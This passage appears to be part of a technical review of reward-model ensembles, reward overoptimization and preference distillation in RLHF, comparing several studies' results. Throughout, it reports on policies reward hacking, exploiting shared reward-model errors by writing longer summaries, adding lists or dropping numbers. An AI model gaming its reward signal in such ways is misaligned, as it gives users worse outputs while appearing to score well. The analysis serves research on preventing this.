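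Omitting labels also makes each member less accurate. In each of eight simulated tests in *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles* (2022), bootstrapped networks had larger errors than networks trained on all the data, by 3% to 38%. For this reason, Coste and colleagues trained all their ensemble members on the same data.

To avoid omitting examples, Jain and Bates draw the weights from a Dirichlet distribution, so every example keeps some positive weight. This would not help in the bandit, where C's fitted score is infinite at any positive weight. Even if training stops early, reducing the label's weight to a tenth narrows the gap by only about 2.3.

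If a linear model can separate the labels, giving the training examples different positive weights doesn't change the largest-margin direction that gradient descent approaches. In line with this, *Posterior Uncertainty Quantification in Neural Networks using Data Augmentation* (2024) found only a small difference between reweighted and seed-only ensembles of neural networks trained on separable data.

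Neural network members that never saw C's lucky win may still score C highly if it resembles responses that won other comparisons. The minimum score across the ensemble will then be too high to rule C out.

### Wrong agreement far from the training data

A trained policy may write responses quite different from the labelled ones. Suppose raters slightly prefer longer summaries, and the labelled summaries differ in length by at most 20 words. Five linear reward models learn to add 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 points for every ten extra words.

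For a summary with ten extra words, the members' scores range from 0.8 to 1.2. For one with 100 extra words, they range from 8 to 12. The members disagree more about the longer summary, but the lowest of its five scores is still 8. Raters might find it far too long, but no label records that.

Taking the minimum doesn't solve the problem, because the minimum also rises with every extra word. Subtracting half the variance lowers the reward only once the summary has more than 500 extra words.

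Eisenstein and colleagues say this kind of extrapolation is probably why ensembles miss some forms of reward hacking. Ensembles can estimate uncertainty well for examples near the decision boundary, where a model is close to changing its prediction, but they underestimate it far from the training data. The policy can move into regions where all the members make the same extrapolation error.

Shared pretraining makes such agreement more likely. Gleave and Irving suggest that fine-tuning needs few labels because it keeps each model close to its pretrained starting point, but that this also keeps the ensemble members close to one another. They propose pretraining several smaller models instead of one large one.

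Using different pretraining seeds can't correct a mistaken pattern that the labels support, such as "longer is better". Eisenstein and colleagues therefore recommend studying methods that explicitly represent how far responses have shifted from the preference data, so that an unfamiliar response can count as uncertain even when every ensemble member scores it highly.

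## What experiments with reward-model ensembles found

Disagreement between ensemble members can reveal only the errors they do not share. Since 2022, several groups have tested how much ensembles help with real reward models. Ensembles have usually outperformed a single reward model of the same size, often by a modest margin, but they have done worse than larger single models and some newer methods that need only one reward model.

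### Disagreement as a predictor of error

Gleave and Irving tested whether disagreement among ensemble members could help a developer choose which pairs to label. They used the Reddit summaries and a pretrained language model with 417 million parameters. Every ensemble member started from this model, but they differed in the initial weights of the output layer and in which labels they trained on.

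At each step, the program drew 16 unlabelled pairs at random and selected one to be labelled, until it had 4,096 labels. One version selected the pair on which the ensemble members disagreed most, and another selected the pair whose predicted probability was closest to one half. Neither produced a significantly more accurate reward model than random selection. In an earlier study by Paul Christiano and colleagues, a similar method had worked in about three quarters of the simulated robotics tasks and Atari games.

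Gleave and Irving ran a second experiment to find the reason. They trained one model on the full dataset and treated its preference probabilities as the truth. They then drew new labels from those probabilities, trained ensembles on those labels, and compared the members' disagreement on each pair with the ensemble's error. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42, the highest they found.

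A correlation of 0.36 between disagreement and error is weak. If the two followed a joint normal distribution, the one of two randomly chosen pairs with more disagreement would also have the larger error 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Training each ensemble member on a different selection of labels raised the correlation slightly, but the difference was not statistically significant.

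The ensemble's combined probabilities were well calibrated, but disagreement among its members did little to show which predictions were wrong. Gleave and Irving suspected that this was because shared pretraining had made the members too similar.

These experiments covered only summarisation and did not include policy training. Policy training favours responses with unusually high scores, and ensemble members may disagree more about these than about ordinary summaries. An ensemble could therefore protect a policy even if disagreement among its members predicts errors poorly on typical pairs.

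### Ensembles against a simulated true reward

Coste and colleagues tested that possibility with the design that Gao, Schulman and Hilton had used to measure overoptimization. A "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced human raters. It labelled two responses to each of 46,000 prompts, and its scores later served as the true reward.

Coste and colleagues then trained smaller reward models, with 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters, on these labels for five epochs. In some runs, they reversed 25% or 35% of the labels to imitate disagreement between raters. Each ensemble had five members that differed only in their fine-tuning seed.

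The experiments used each ensemble in two ways. The first was best-of-n selection, which generates n responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest score. The largest n was 12,500, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8.4 from the original policy. The second was training a 1.4-billion-parameter policy with PPO for 3,000 steps.

In best-of-n selection with the 44-million-parameter models, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% over the average single model when the labels had no noise, and by about 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Improvements were about this size whether the ensemble's scores were combined by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus half the variance. With noisy labels, only the mean still led to overoptimization at large n.

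These percentages depend on the arbitrary zero point of the gold model's scores. A rise from 1.00 to 1.75 is a 75% improvement, but if 1 were added to every score, the same rise would be a 38% improvement. Win rates don't have this problem. With noisy labels, responses chosen by the 44-million-parameter ensembles beat those chosen by a single model about 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no improvement.

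The other two sizes gave the following win rates against single models, again with a quarter of the labels reversed:

| Size of each member | Best-of-n, mean | Best-of-n, variance penalty | PPO, mean | PPO, variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% | 56.2% | 63.1% |

In PPO, the mean of five very small models was hardly better than a single one. Subtracting the variance helped at both sizes.

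In PPO without a KL penalty, taking the minimum reward across the ensemble or penalizing its variance reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. With a KL penalty of 0.01, the gold score no longer fell, even in a run of 10,000 steps. A policy trained on a single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2 to avoid overoptimization, which considerably limited its improvement. The main benefit of the ensemble in PPO was therefore that it worked with a KL penalty one-twentieth as large.

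When a quarter of the labels were wrong, the variance between members was much higher from the start of PPO, although all five had trained on the same labels. The members apparently generalised from the same mistakes in different ways, so a seed-only ensemble's disagreement on new responses can hint at label errors. During PPO, the variance grew by a factor of about 2.5 when the policy maximised the mean score, but by only about 20% when the reward included a small variance penalty.

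Validation loss poorly predicted which single models were safe to optimise. Among the five 44-million-parameter models trained on clean labels, the one with the highest validation loss did not lead to overoptimisation in best-of-n selection, while some with lower losses did.

Coste and colleagues also varied the size of the ensemble. Four members did noticeably better than three, and a fifth usually added little.

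The experiment may make ensembles look better than they would in practice. Developers often train reward models for only one epoch, so a single model trained for five may be a weak baseline. The gold score can also miss mistakes that people would notice. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, policies using the minimum or the variance penalty all named the same airport but gave its distance as 11, 24, 43 and 70 miles.

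### Human labels and separately pretrained members

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference labels and tested ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds. Their reward models had 220 million, 770 million or 3 billion parameters. Two of their tasks were summarising Reddit posts and giving helpful replies, the latter with Anthropic's data. For a third task, writing news summaries that agree with the article, they used reward models trained to judge single summaries.

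The 25 reward models for each task and size were almost equally accurate on held-out data, so accuracy alone gave little reason to prefer one to another. For example, the models with 3 billion parameters averaged 71.4% accuracy on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

The models differed much more once they were used to choose responses. In one test, a 3-billion-parameter model picked the best of 64 summaries, and the other models then scored its choice:

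| Model giving the score | Average score, random summary | Average score, best of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| The model that chose it | 0.67 | 2.88 |
| Models with the same pretraining seed | 0.67 | 2.63 |
| Models with other pretraining seeds | 0.67 | 2.35 |

Models with the same pretraining seed measured 89% of the apparent improvement, while models with other seeds measured 76%. Some of the improvement therefore came from errors specific to one model, and models that shared its pretraining were more likely to make the same errors. Two models with the same pretraining seed picked the same summary out of 64 in 43% of cases, compared with 26% for models with different seeds.

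As PPO training went on, the reward models also disagreed more about how to rank the policy's summaries, especially when the KL penalty was weak and the models had different pretraining seeds.

Eisenstein and colleagues then combined the models in groups of five. The table shows how often a larger reward model scored the selected response above one from the original policy. The ensembles in the table use the mean of their members' scores.

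| Task | Size of each model | Single model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, best of 64 | 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| | 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| | 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Helpful replies, best of 32 | 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| | 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| | 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

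Ensembles beat single models of the same size in every comparison, and varying the pretraining seed always helped more than varying the fine-tuning seed. Ensembles with different fine-tuning seeds improved on a single model by 1.4 to 2.6 percentage points, and those with different pretraining seeds improved on it by 2.5 to 5.8 points.

Ensembles look less favourable if the developer could instead train one larger model with the same resources. Five models of 220 million parameters have 1.1 billion in total, but they did worse on summaries than a single model of 770 million, by 7 points or more. Five models of 770 million parameters with different pretraining seeds roughly matched a single model of 3 billion on summaries (85.0% against 85.3%) and did slightly better on helpful replies. When the five models differed only in their fine-tuning seeds, they were 3.9 points behind the 3-billion-parameter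 model on summaries and about level with it on helpful replies.

The larger reward model used to evaluate these results was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so it may have shared some of their errors. Google's PaLM 2 language model, a second evaluator that was not trained on that data, also preferred the ensembles' choices to those of single models on both tasks. In its evaluations, using different pretraining seeds gave a significant advantage on summaries but not on helpful replies.

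### Overoptimization that starts later

Reinforcement learning moved the policies further than best-of-n selection did, and the benefit of ensembles was sometimes much larger. The table shows the average score that the larger reward model gave to helpful replies when each policy trained against 220-million-parameter models, with the mean score for ensembles:

| KL penalty β | Single model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
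|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

With a strong penalty, the choice of reward model hardly mattered. At a penalty of 0.05, the policy trained with a single reward model was already getting worse, while the policy trained with an ensemble of separately pretrained reward models was still improving. At 0.025, all three policies were past their peak. The policy trained with the ensemble moved further from the reference policy before its quality fell, and it reached a higher peak.

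Larger reward models did better. With separately pretrained ensemble members of 770 million or 3 billion parameters, the average score on these two preference tasks did not fall over the tested range of penalties. That score came from a judge trained on the same labels as the reward models. When PaLM 2 was the judge, win rates fell in some of the runs that had moved furthest from the original policy, so a judge trained on the same labels can miss some of the damage.

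The choice of combination rule made little difference, though in best-of-n selection the mean was usually at or near the top and the minimum was generally worse. Coste and colleagues had found that more cautious rules did better, but they selected from up to 12,500 responses, which gives a KL divergence of up to 8.4. Selecting from 64 gives at most 3.2, and a mean score may be safe at that level even if it is not at 8.4.

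### Errors that every member shared

Eisenstein and colleagues also looked at what the trained policies wrote. They found five changes that the ensemble did not prevent, although its members had different pretraining seeds:

- Lists appeared in about 50% of helpful replies after training, up from about 8% in the preference data.
- Reddit summaries became about twice as long.
- The longest passage copied from the post also doubled in length.
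- News summaries trained for factual accuracy became much shorter.
- Those news summaries also left out more of the numbers in the article.

Policies trained on the individual members changed in much the same way. Three of the five members produced roughly the same rise in lists as the ensemble.

Some of these preferences had a basis in the labels. Raters slightly favoured longer summaries and summaries that copied more, and policy training greatly amplified both tendencies. On average, the trained policies' summaries were much longer than the ones raters had preferred. The preference for lists is harder to explain, because lists were about equally common among preferred and rejected replies. The ensemble members must have learned some related feature that is common in lists, or extrapolated in the same wrong direction.

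On the factuality task, ensembles helped only slightly, and the pretraining seed made little difference. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all the models found the same easy strategy, since a short summary with few details has less room for mistakes.

These changes are suspicious because the averages for the policies' responses moved far from those in the preference data. But a list or a longer summary is not always worse, and no human raters judged these changes.

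### Why the two studies reached different conclusions

Coste and colleagues concluded that cautious ensembles practically eliminate overoptimization in best-of-n selection, and also in PPO with a small KL penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. The two studies tested different things, so their measurements conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

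The labels are probably the most important difference. In the study by Coste and colleagues, the gold model that later supplied the true reward also produced the labels, and the added errors were random. Random errors do not consistently favour long answers or lists, so the ensemble members had no shared bias to learn from them. Human labels can consistently favour such answers, and every member trained on them will tend to pick up that bias.

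The studies also checked for overoptimization in different ways. Coste and colleagues relied mainly on the gold score, which cannot reveal a flaw that the gold model also rewards. Eisenstein and colleagues compared the policies' outputs with the preference data, which could reveal patterns that a score might miss.

The two groups also ran reinforcement learning differently. Coste and colleagues followed the gold score over a fixed number of steps. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy for each KL penalty until it had roughly converged. They point out that a policy measured partway through training may not yet have found the highest reward available at its distance from the reference policy, so it may not have found the reward model's worst errors.

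The choice of members does not explain the gap. Coste and colleagues used only fine-tuning seeds, which should have made their ensembles weaker.

### Cheaper ensembles

A full ensemble has to store and run every member, which is expensive for large models. Cheaper versions share most of the weights, which limits how much the members can disagree:

| Version | What differs between members | What it gives up |
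|---|---|---|
| Separate pretraining | All weights | Nothing, but costs the most |
| Separate fine-tuning | All weights, from one starting point | Differences from pretraining |
| Low-rank adapters | Small matrices added to shared weights | Larger changes to the shared model |
| Several output heads | Only the last layer | Any difference in how members represent text |
| Averaged weights | Nothing, once averaged | All information about disagreement |

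Yuanzhao Zhai and colleagues proposed reward ensembles made of low-rank adapters, which replace a full update to a weight matrix with the product of two narrow matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-8 adapter has about 66,000 parameters, compared with 16.8 million for the full matrix. Eisenstein and colleagues note that the adapter approach, like weight averaging, has only been applied to ensemble members that share their pretraining, so it leaves out differences in pretraining, the source of diversity that helped most in their tests.

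*Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) gave a single reward model three output heads and used the lowest of their scores. The policy and the reward model each had 1.3 billion parameters, and a 6.7-billion-parameter model supplied the true reward. Averaged over three seeds, PPO with the three-head model reached a similar true reward to PPO with three separate models, and both avoided the decline in true reward that occurred with a single reward model with one head. The three-head model needed one epoch of training, compared with three for the full ensemble.

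They chose three members, saying that Coste and colleagues had found no gain from adding more. But Coste and colleagues report a noticeable gain from three to four, so the full ensemble in this comparison might have been stronger with a fourth member.

Output heads can only disagree about features that the shared model represents. If heads i and j have weights W<sub>i</sub> and W<sub>j</sub>, the difference between their reward gaps for a pair is

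$$\Delta r_i-\Delta r_j = (W_i-W_j)\cdot(h_w-h_l),$$

where h<sub>w</sub> and h<sub>l</sub> are the hidden states of the two responses. When the hidden states are almost the same, as with the two nearly identical programs in the prime-factor example, every head gives almost the same gap. A separately trained model might represent the two programs differently and notice the mistake.

Weight averaging merges several fine-tuned reward models into one, so scoring a response takes no more compute than with a single model. The models usually need to start from the same pretrained weights, because corresponding weights in separately pretrained networks can have different functions. Merging may average out some of the models' individual errors, but it produces only one score per response, so a developer can no longer take the minimum or subtract the variance. The five-model average that Fu and colleagues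 compared with reward shaping was merged this way.

### Comparisons with newer single-model methods

Some newer methods try to measure how far a response is from the training data, which disagreement often fails to do. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) estimate which tokens (words or parts of words) could come next in the responses that the reward model was trained on. A response is "supported" if all its tokens have positive probability under this estimate.

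Researchers collected responses from throughout policy training and paired each one with a response from the initial policy. The reward model agreed with a gold model on 75.9% of pairs when the responses were supported, about as often as on its test set, but on only 58.1% when they were unsupported. Unsupported responses became more common as the policy trained.

Behavior-supported policy optimization (BSPO) gives unsupported tokens the lowest possible value during reinforcement learning, so the policy learns to avoid them. Unlike an ensemble, it can reject a response that every reward model would score highly. Since a language model normally gives every token at least a tiny probability, BSPO needs a probability cutoff in practice to decide which tokens count as unsupported. It also can't correct a bias already present in supported responses, such as a mild preference for longer responses.

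*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) compared an ensemble, BSPO and several other methods. The paper's own method, SignCert-PO, uses one reward model and estimates how easily each of that model's judgements could be reversed.

Their tests used Dr.GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that generates a group of responses to each prompt. It makes responses that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. A response's advantage, A, is its score minus that average. If a small change to the reward model would reverse the sign of A, the policy may be learning in the wrong direction.

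SignCert-PO considers changes to the output layer only. The smallest change that could reverse the sign has length

$$\Delta = \frac{|A|}{\|h-\bar h\|},$$

where h is the response's hidden state and h̄ is the group's average. The method multiplies the response's advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is the size of error it allows for. Suppose two responses both have an advantage of 0.5, and their hidden states lie at distances 1 and 5 from the average. Their values of Δ are 0.5 and 0.1. With ε at 0.2, the first response keeps 60% of its advantage, while the second has its advantage reversed. An unusual response therefore needs a higher score than a typical one to have the same effect on the policy.

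The ensemble score was the mean of three reward models' scores minus their variance. Each of the three was smaller than the single reward model, to keep the total number of parameters similar. The table shows how often each policy's responses beat human-written ones, or other reference responses, according to a gold model that the policy did not train on. AdvPO also uses one reward model, and estimates uncertainty from that model's hidden states and training data.

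| Task and policy | Before training | Single model | Ensemble | BSPO | AdvPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 40.4% | 47.0% | 60.0% |
| Reddit summaries, Qwen 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% | 78.3% | 58.1% | 66.0% |
| Reddit summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 50.0% | 69.1% | 72.0% |
| Reddit summaries, Qwen 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% | 63.1% | 90.0% | 91.2% |
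| AlpacaFarm instructions, Qwen 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 31.3% | 36.0% | 48.6% |
| AlpacaFarm instructions, Qwen 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 43.8% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

Policies trained with the ensemble did worse than those trained with the single model in all four summarisation tests, and in the first, the ensemble-trained policy ended up worse than before training. The ensemble gave better results in both AlpacaFarm tests, but only because training with the single model had made the policies worse. The ensemble-trained policies showed no clear improvement there, finishing within about one percentage point of where they had started.

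The smaller members probably account for part of this. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that several small models often did no better than one larger model. But Ono and colleagues report that larger reward models did not improve the ensemble's results for the 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy. Another possible reason is that the gold model's labels had no added errors, and Coste and colleagues found ensembles less useful with clean labels. Three members may also be too few.

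The comparison has some weaknesses. Most of the ensemble's results come from a single training run, and repeated runs varied by several points. Ono and colleagues also chose each method's settings by its win rate under the gold model, which would not be available with human raters. The differences between methods are large in some rows, but the methods' ranking changes from row to row. On summaries, BSPO had the best result for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy but the worst of any trained policy for the 3-billion-parameter one.

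SignCert-PO did not remove the need for the KL penalty either. When Ono and colleagues lowered the penalty from 0.01 to 0.001 for the smallest policy, the true reward collapsed with both SignCert-PO and ordinary training.

*RewardUQ* (2026) also found that no method of estimating a reward model's uncertainty was consistently best. It tested the accuracy of the reward models and their uncertainty estimates directly, without training any policies, so its results can't show which method would best prevent overoptimization.

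Coste and colleagues trained every policy against reward models fitted to a fixed set of labels. They did not test whether ensembles help as much in online RLHF, where developers keep collecting labels on the policy's latest responses and retrain the reward model on them. New labels could correct an error that all the ensemble's members share, such as a preference for very long summaries, because raters would see those summaries.

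### Noisy labels and sparse labels

None of the ensemble studies by Gleave and Irving, Coste and colleagues, Eisenstein and colleagues, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, or Ono and colleagues varied the number of labels per pair. Coste and colleagues varied the share of wrong labels and the number of pairs, and Ono and colleagues varied the amount of preference data. So we can't tell from these experiments how much of the benefit of ensembles comes from correcting the effects of sparse labels, or whether more labels per pair would make ensembles unnecessary.

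Adding repeated labels to the existing simulations would not always answer the question. In the experiments by Ono and colleagues, the preferred response is always the one the gold model scores higher. Labeling the same pair 100 times would give the same label each time, so a score table would still have an infinite gap between the two responses.

Coste and colleagues reversed labels at random, with a 25% chance for every pair, regardless of how much the gold model's scores for the two responses differed. If each repeated label were reversed independently, labels for the same pair could disagree. With many labels per pair, the fitted reward gap would then approach log 3, or about 1.1, for every pair, so more labels would show which response was better but not by how much.

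Gleave and Irving's simulation would be more suitable because it drew each label from a known preference probability. Repeated labels would split more evenly on close comparisons than on clear ones, as human votes do. A researcher could use the same number of labels to build two datasets, one with many pairs labeled once and one with fewer pairs labeled several times, then train single models and ensembles on each and compare the resulting policies.

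## Distillation: replacing preference labels with reward-model scores

Developers usually use a reward model for reinforcement learning, which requires generating and scoring new responses throughout training. In distillation, a developer trains a reward model on the preference labels, scores a fixed set of response pairs once, and then trains the policy to reproduce the gaps between those scores. This is almost as simple as DPO, but the target for each pair is a finite score gap instead of a win or a loss.

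### The distillation loss

Fisch and colleagues measure the mismatch by squared error:

$$L_{\mathrm{distill}}(r,\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}{\pi(y_2\mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}\right)^2\right].$$

The term with the logarithm is DPO's implicit reward gap. Suppose a rater prefers the first of two summaries, and the reward model scores it 1.1 higher, which corresponds to a preference probability of 0.75. The two losses then respond very differently as the policy's implicit gap widens:

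| Implicit reward gap | DPO loss | Distillation loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 1.21 |
| 1.1 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 2.2 | 0.11 | 1.21 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 15.2 |

DPO keeps widening the gap between the two summaries' implicit rewards, while distillation stops when the gap reaches 1.1. If β is 0.5 and the reference policy generates both summaries equally often, the distilled policy will generate the first about nine times as often as the second.

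IPO also has a finite target, but uses the same one for every pair. The distillation loss reduces to IPO's, up to a constant factor, if the winner's reward is always 1 and the loser's is always 0. With a learned reward model, a close pair can have a target of 0.1 and a clear one a target of 3.

The loss doesn't use the labels themselves, so the two responses can appear in either order, and a developer can add any number of unlabelled pairs. The reward model can also be much larger than the policy, because it isn't needed after it has scored the pairs. In DPO the policy is its own reward model, so the two always have the same size.

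### Which policy the loss selects

Theorem 1 of Fisch and colleagues states when distillation gives the same policy as the KL-penalised objective. It has four conditions:

- The reward is deterministic and finite for every response.
- The reference policy gives every possible response some probability.
- The training pairs cover every possible pair of responses to every prompt.
- Training finds the lowest loss among all possible policies.

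The best policy for the KL-penalised objective has the right gap on every pair, so its distillation loss is zero. Any policy with zero loss must have the same gaps. Since the pairs connect all the responses and the probabilities sum to one, these gaps determine the policy uniquely. This proof works for any positive β, and the reward need not come from a Bradley-Terry model.

No real dataset covers every pair of responses, and the gaps matter even in a small example. For the beach post, suppose the reference probabilities are 0.45 for the winning summary, 0.45 for the losing one and 0.10 for a third summary that no rater saw. If β is 0.1 and the reward model scores the winner 0.2 above the loser, the winner should be 7.4 times as likely as the loser. A policy can match that ratio, and so have zero distillation loss, while writing the third summary 99.9% of the time.

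Distillation therefore solves only one of the two problems with DPO's best fit. It doesn't drive the loser's probability to zero, but it still doesn't determine the combined probability of the winner and loser. Fisch and colleagues' Proposition 6 has the same limitation, since it gives the loser's best probability only when the winner's probability is fixed.

A developer can fix this by scoring more responses. If the reward model scores the third summary halfway between the other two, and the training pairs include it, the only policy with zero loss writes the three summaries 82%, 11% and 7% of the time. Fisch and colleagues suggest reusing the labelled pairs as the natural choice, but a developer who does only that doesn't get this benefit.

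### Whether a finite reward prevents the degeneracy

Fisch and colleagues argue that any reward model with real-valued scores avoids DPO's degenerate policies, because it gives every response a preference probability above zero. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) makes the stronger claim that DPO loses the regularisation provided by a reward model's "bounded output range".

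The stronger claim is wrong for an ordinary reward model, whose linear output layer can produce a score of any size. The weaker claim is true but offers little protection, because a reward model fitted by maximum likelihood to separable labels also has no finite best fit, so its gaps depend on when training stops. In the earlier calculation for a single pair, the gap is 4.6 after a training time of 100 and 6.9 after 1,000. To reproduce these gaps with β at 0.1, the policy must change the odds between the two responses by factors of about 10<sup>20</sup> and 10<sup>30</sup>, which leaves the losing response with a probability above zero but so small that the policy will never generate it in practice.

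DPO meets the same standard because a language model gives every response a positive probability throughout training. Its implicit rewards also stay finite, since the loss never reaches its limit in practice.

Any real protection must come from restraining the reward model, for example through early stopping, a penalty on its scores, or features that similar pairs share. Early stopping does not obviously explain the results of Fisch and colleagues, because their reward models trained for 3,000 steps of 64 pairs, or about 6.4 passes through 30,000 pairs, while their policies made about 5.3 passes. Zhu and colleagues saw the test loss of reward models start to rise after one or two passes.

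One clear benefit of splitting the training into two stages is that β again limits how far the policy moves. If the reward model stops with a gap of 6.9 between two responses, distilling it with β at 10 changes their odds by a factor of 2, and further training leaves them there. DPO with the same β would keep pushing the odds past that point. A larger β can therefore correct uniformly inflated gaps, as it does in reinforcement learning. But if a bad response scores far ahead because it happened to win one comparison, distillation copies that mistake into the policy.

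Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, tested whether a separate reward model learns more from the same labels than DPO does. A 7-billion-parameter reward model replaced the raters of Anthropic's data. They trained a reward model and a DPO policy from the same Pythia model (1.4 or 2.8 billion parameters) with the same optimiser, learning rate and batch size. The trained reward model's preference probabilities were closer to the true ones than the DPO policy's, and it judged newly generated responses more accurately.

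A reward model can't add information that the labels lack, so the difference must lie in how the two models generalise from them. The comparison of probabilities may be unreliable, because the formula Zhang, Zhou and Cai give for DPO's probabilities omits β. If their measurement omitted it too, a β of 0.1 would make every gap between scores ten times too wide and the probabilities far too extreme. The difference in accuracy would remain, because accuracy depends only on which response scores higher.

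### Training against several reward models

One reward model may be badly wrong, so Fisch and colleagues also consider a set S of plausible ones. They look for the policy that improves most on the reference policy according to whichever model in the set rates the improvement lowest:

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{r\in S}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

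Subtracting the reference policy's average reward removes the arbitrary constants that make it hard to compare ensemble members' scores.

If the set of reward models is too small, it may contain no good approximation to the true reward. If it is too large, any change from the reference policy will lower the average reward under some member, so the best pessimistic policy is the reference itself. For example, suppose the reference policy writes two responses equally often, one reward model scores the first higher by 1, and another scores the second higher by 1. Any move away from 50/50 lowers the average reward under one of the models, so the pessimistic policy stays at 50/50.

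This example also reveals a gap in Theorem 2, which Fisch and colleagues use to turn the objective into a training loss. According to the theorem, each reward model in the set has a best policy, and the pessimistic policy is whichever of these is closest to the reference policy. With β at 1, that policy would produce one of the responses 73% of the time. Its worst-case value is −0.34, which is lower than the reference policy's value of 0. The proof swaps the order of the maximum and the minimum, which is valid if the set includes every weighted average of its members but not, in general, if it contains only a few separate models.

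The loss they train with is

$$\min_{r\in S} L_{\mathrm{distill}}(r,\pi)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)\big].$$

In each batch, the policy moves towards the reward model whose gaps are closest to its own. If three models give a pair gaps of 0.5, 1 and 4, and the policy starts with a gap of zero, it moves towards 0.5. The rule favours small changes, regardless of which model rates the policy worst.

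The second term is a forward KL divergence, with the reference policy first. The usual penalty puts the trained policy first, and the two divergences differ greatly when the trained policy stops producing a response that the reference policy produces. If the reference policy produces two responses equally often and the trained policy produces one of them 99.9% of the time, the usual divergence is 0.69 and the forward one is 2.76. As the rarer response's probability under the trained policy approaches zero, the usual divergence stays below 0.70, but the forward one grows without limit.

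The forward term also settles what distillation leaves open in the beach example:

| Policy | Winner | Loser | Third summary | Distillation loss | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Same share for the third summary | 0.793 | 0.107 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.39 |
| Mostly the third summary | 0.0009 | 0.0001 | 0.999 | 0 | 6.28 |

The last two policies reproduce the reward gap equally well. Even a very small γ favours the one that leaves the third summary at 10%.

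Training results are consistent with this. Fisch and colleagues added the forward term to DPO and to distillation, calculating it on samples from the reference policy rather than on the labelled responses. Even so, the labelled responses lost less of their probability than they did without the term, which suggests that distillation alone had not prevented the loss.

### Pessimistic DPO

The same penalty works without a reward model. Pessimistic DPO adds the forward KL term to the ordinary DPO loss, which amounts to being pessimistic over all the implicit rewards that fit the labels nearly as well as the best fit. Widening an implicit reward gap from 5 to 10 barely lowers the DPO loss, so these rewards include finite ones, which the penalty favours.

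Fisch and colleagues derive its finite target for one pair, the log(α − 1) given earlier, by holding the winner's probability fixed. Lowering the loser's probability then reduces the DPO loss at a rate proportional to σ(−g), where g is the implicit reward gap, and increases the penalty at a constant rate. The two balance when

$$\sigma(-g)=\frac{1}{\alpha},\qquad\text{so}\qquad g=\log(\alpha-1),$$

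where a larger α means a weaker penalty. As with label smoothing, the target is the same for every pair with one label, so pessimistic DPO cannot separate close preferences from clear ones as a good reward model might.

### Summaries with an added length bias

Fisch and colleagues tested these methods on the Reddit summaries. They trained an "oracle" reward model on the human labels, used it to relabel every pair, and later treated its scores as the true reward. The oracle preferred the longer summary in 61% of pairs, where "longer" means having at least 10% more tokens.

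They then selected seven training sets of 30,000 pairs. The longer summary won in 20% of the pairs in the first set, and this share rose by ten points per set to 80% in the last. The first set teaches a strong preference for short summaries, although the oracle has no such preference.

For the ensemble, they drew five subsets from each training set, in which the longer summary won 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 80% of the time, and trained a reward model on each, so that the models would differ in how much they favoured length. This limits the size of some subsets. A training set in which the longer summary won 20% of the time contains only 6,000 such pairs, so a subset in which it won 80% of the time can have at most 7,500 pairs.

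All the models started from PaLM-2-XS, a small version of Google's PaLM 2, and Fisch and colleagues tuned β separately for each method and training set. The best method depended on the direction of the bias:

- When the longer summary won half the time or less, every version of distillation beat both DPO and IPO, and the ensemble generally did best.
- When the longer summary won more than 60% of the time, distillation from a single reward model did best, again significantly better than DPO and IPO.

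Pessimistic DPO had no advantage over the distillation methods, so the scores themselves seem to matter more than the forward KL term.

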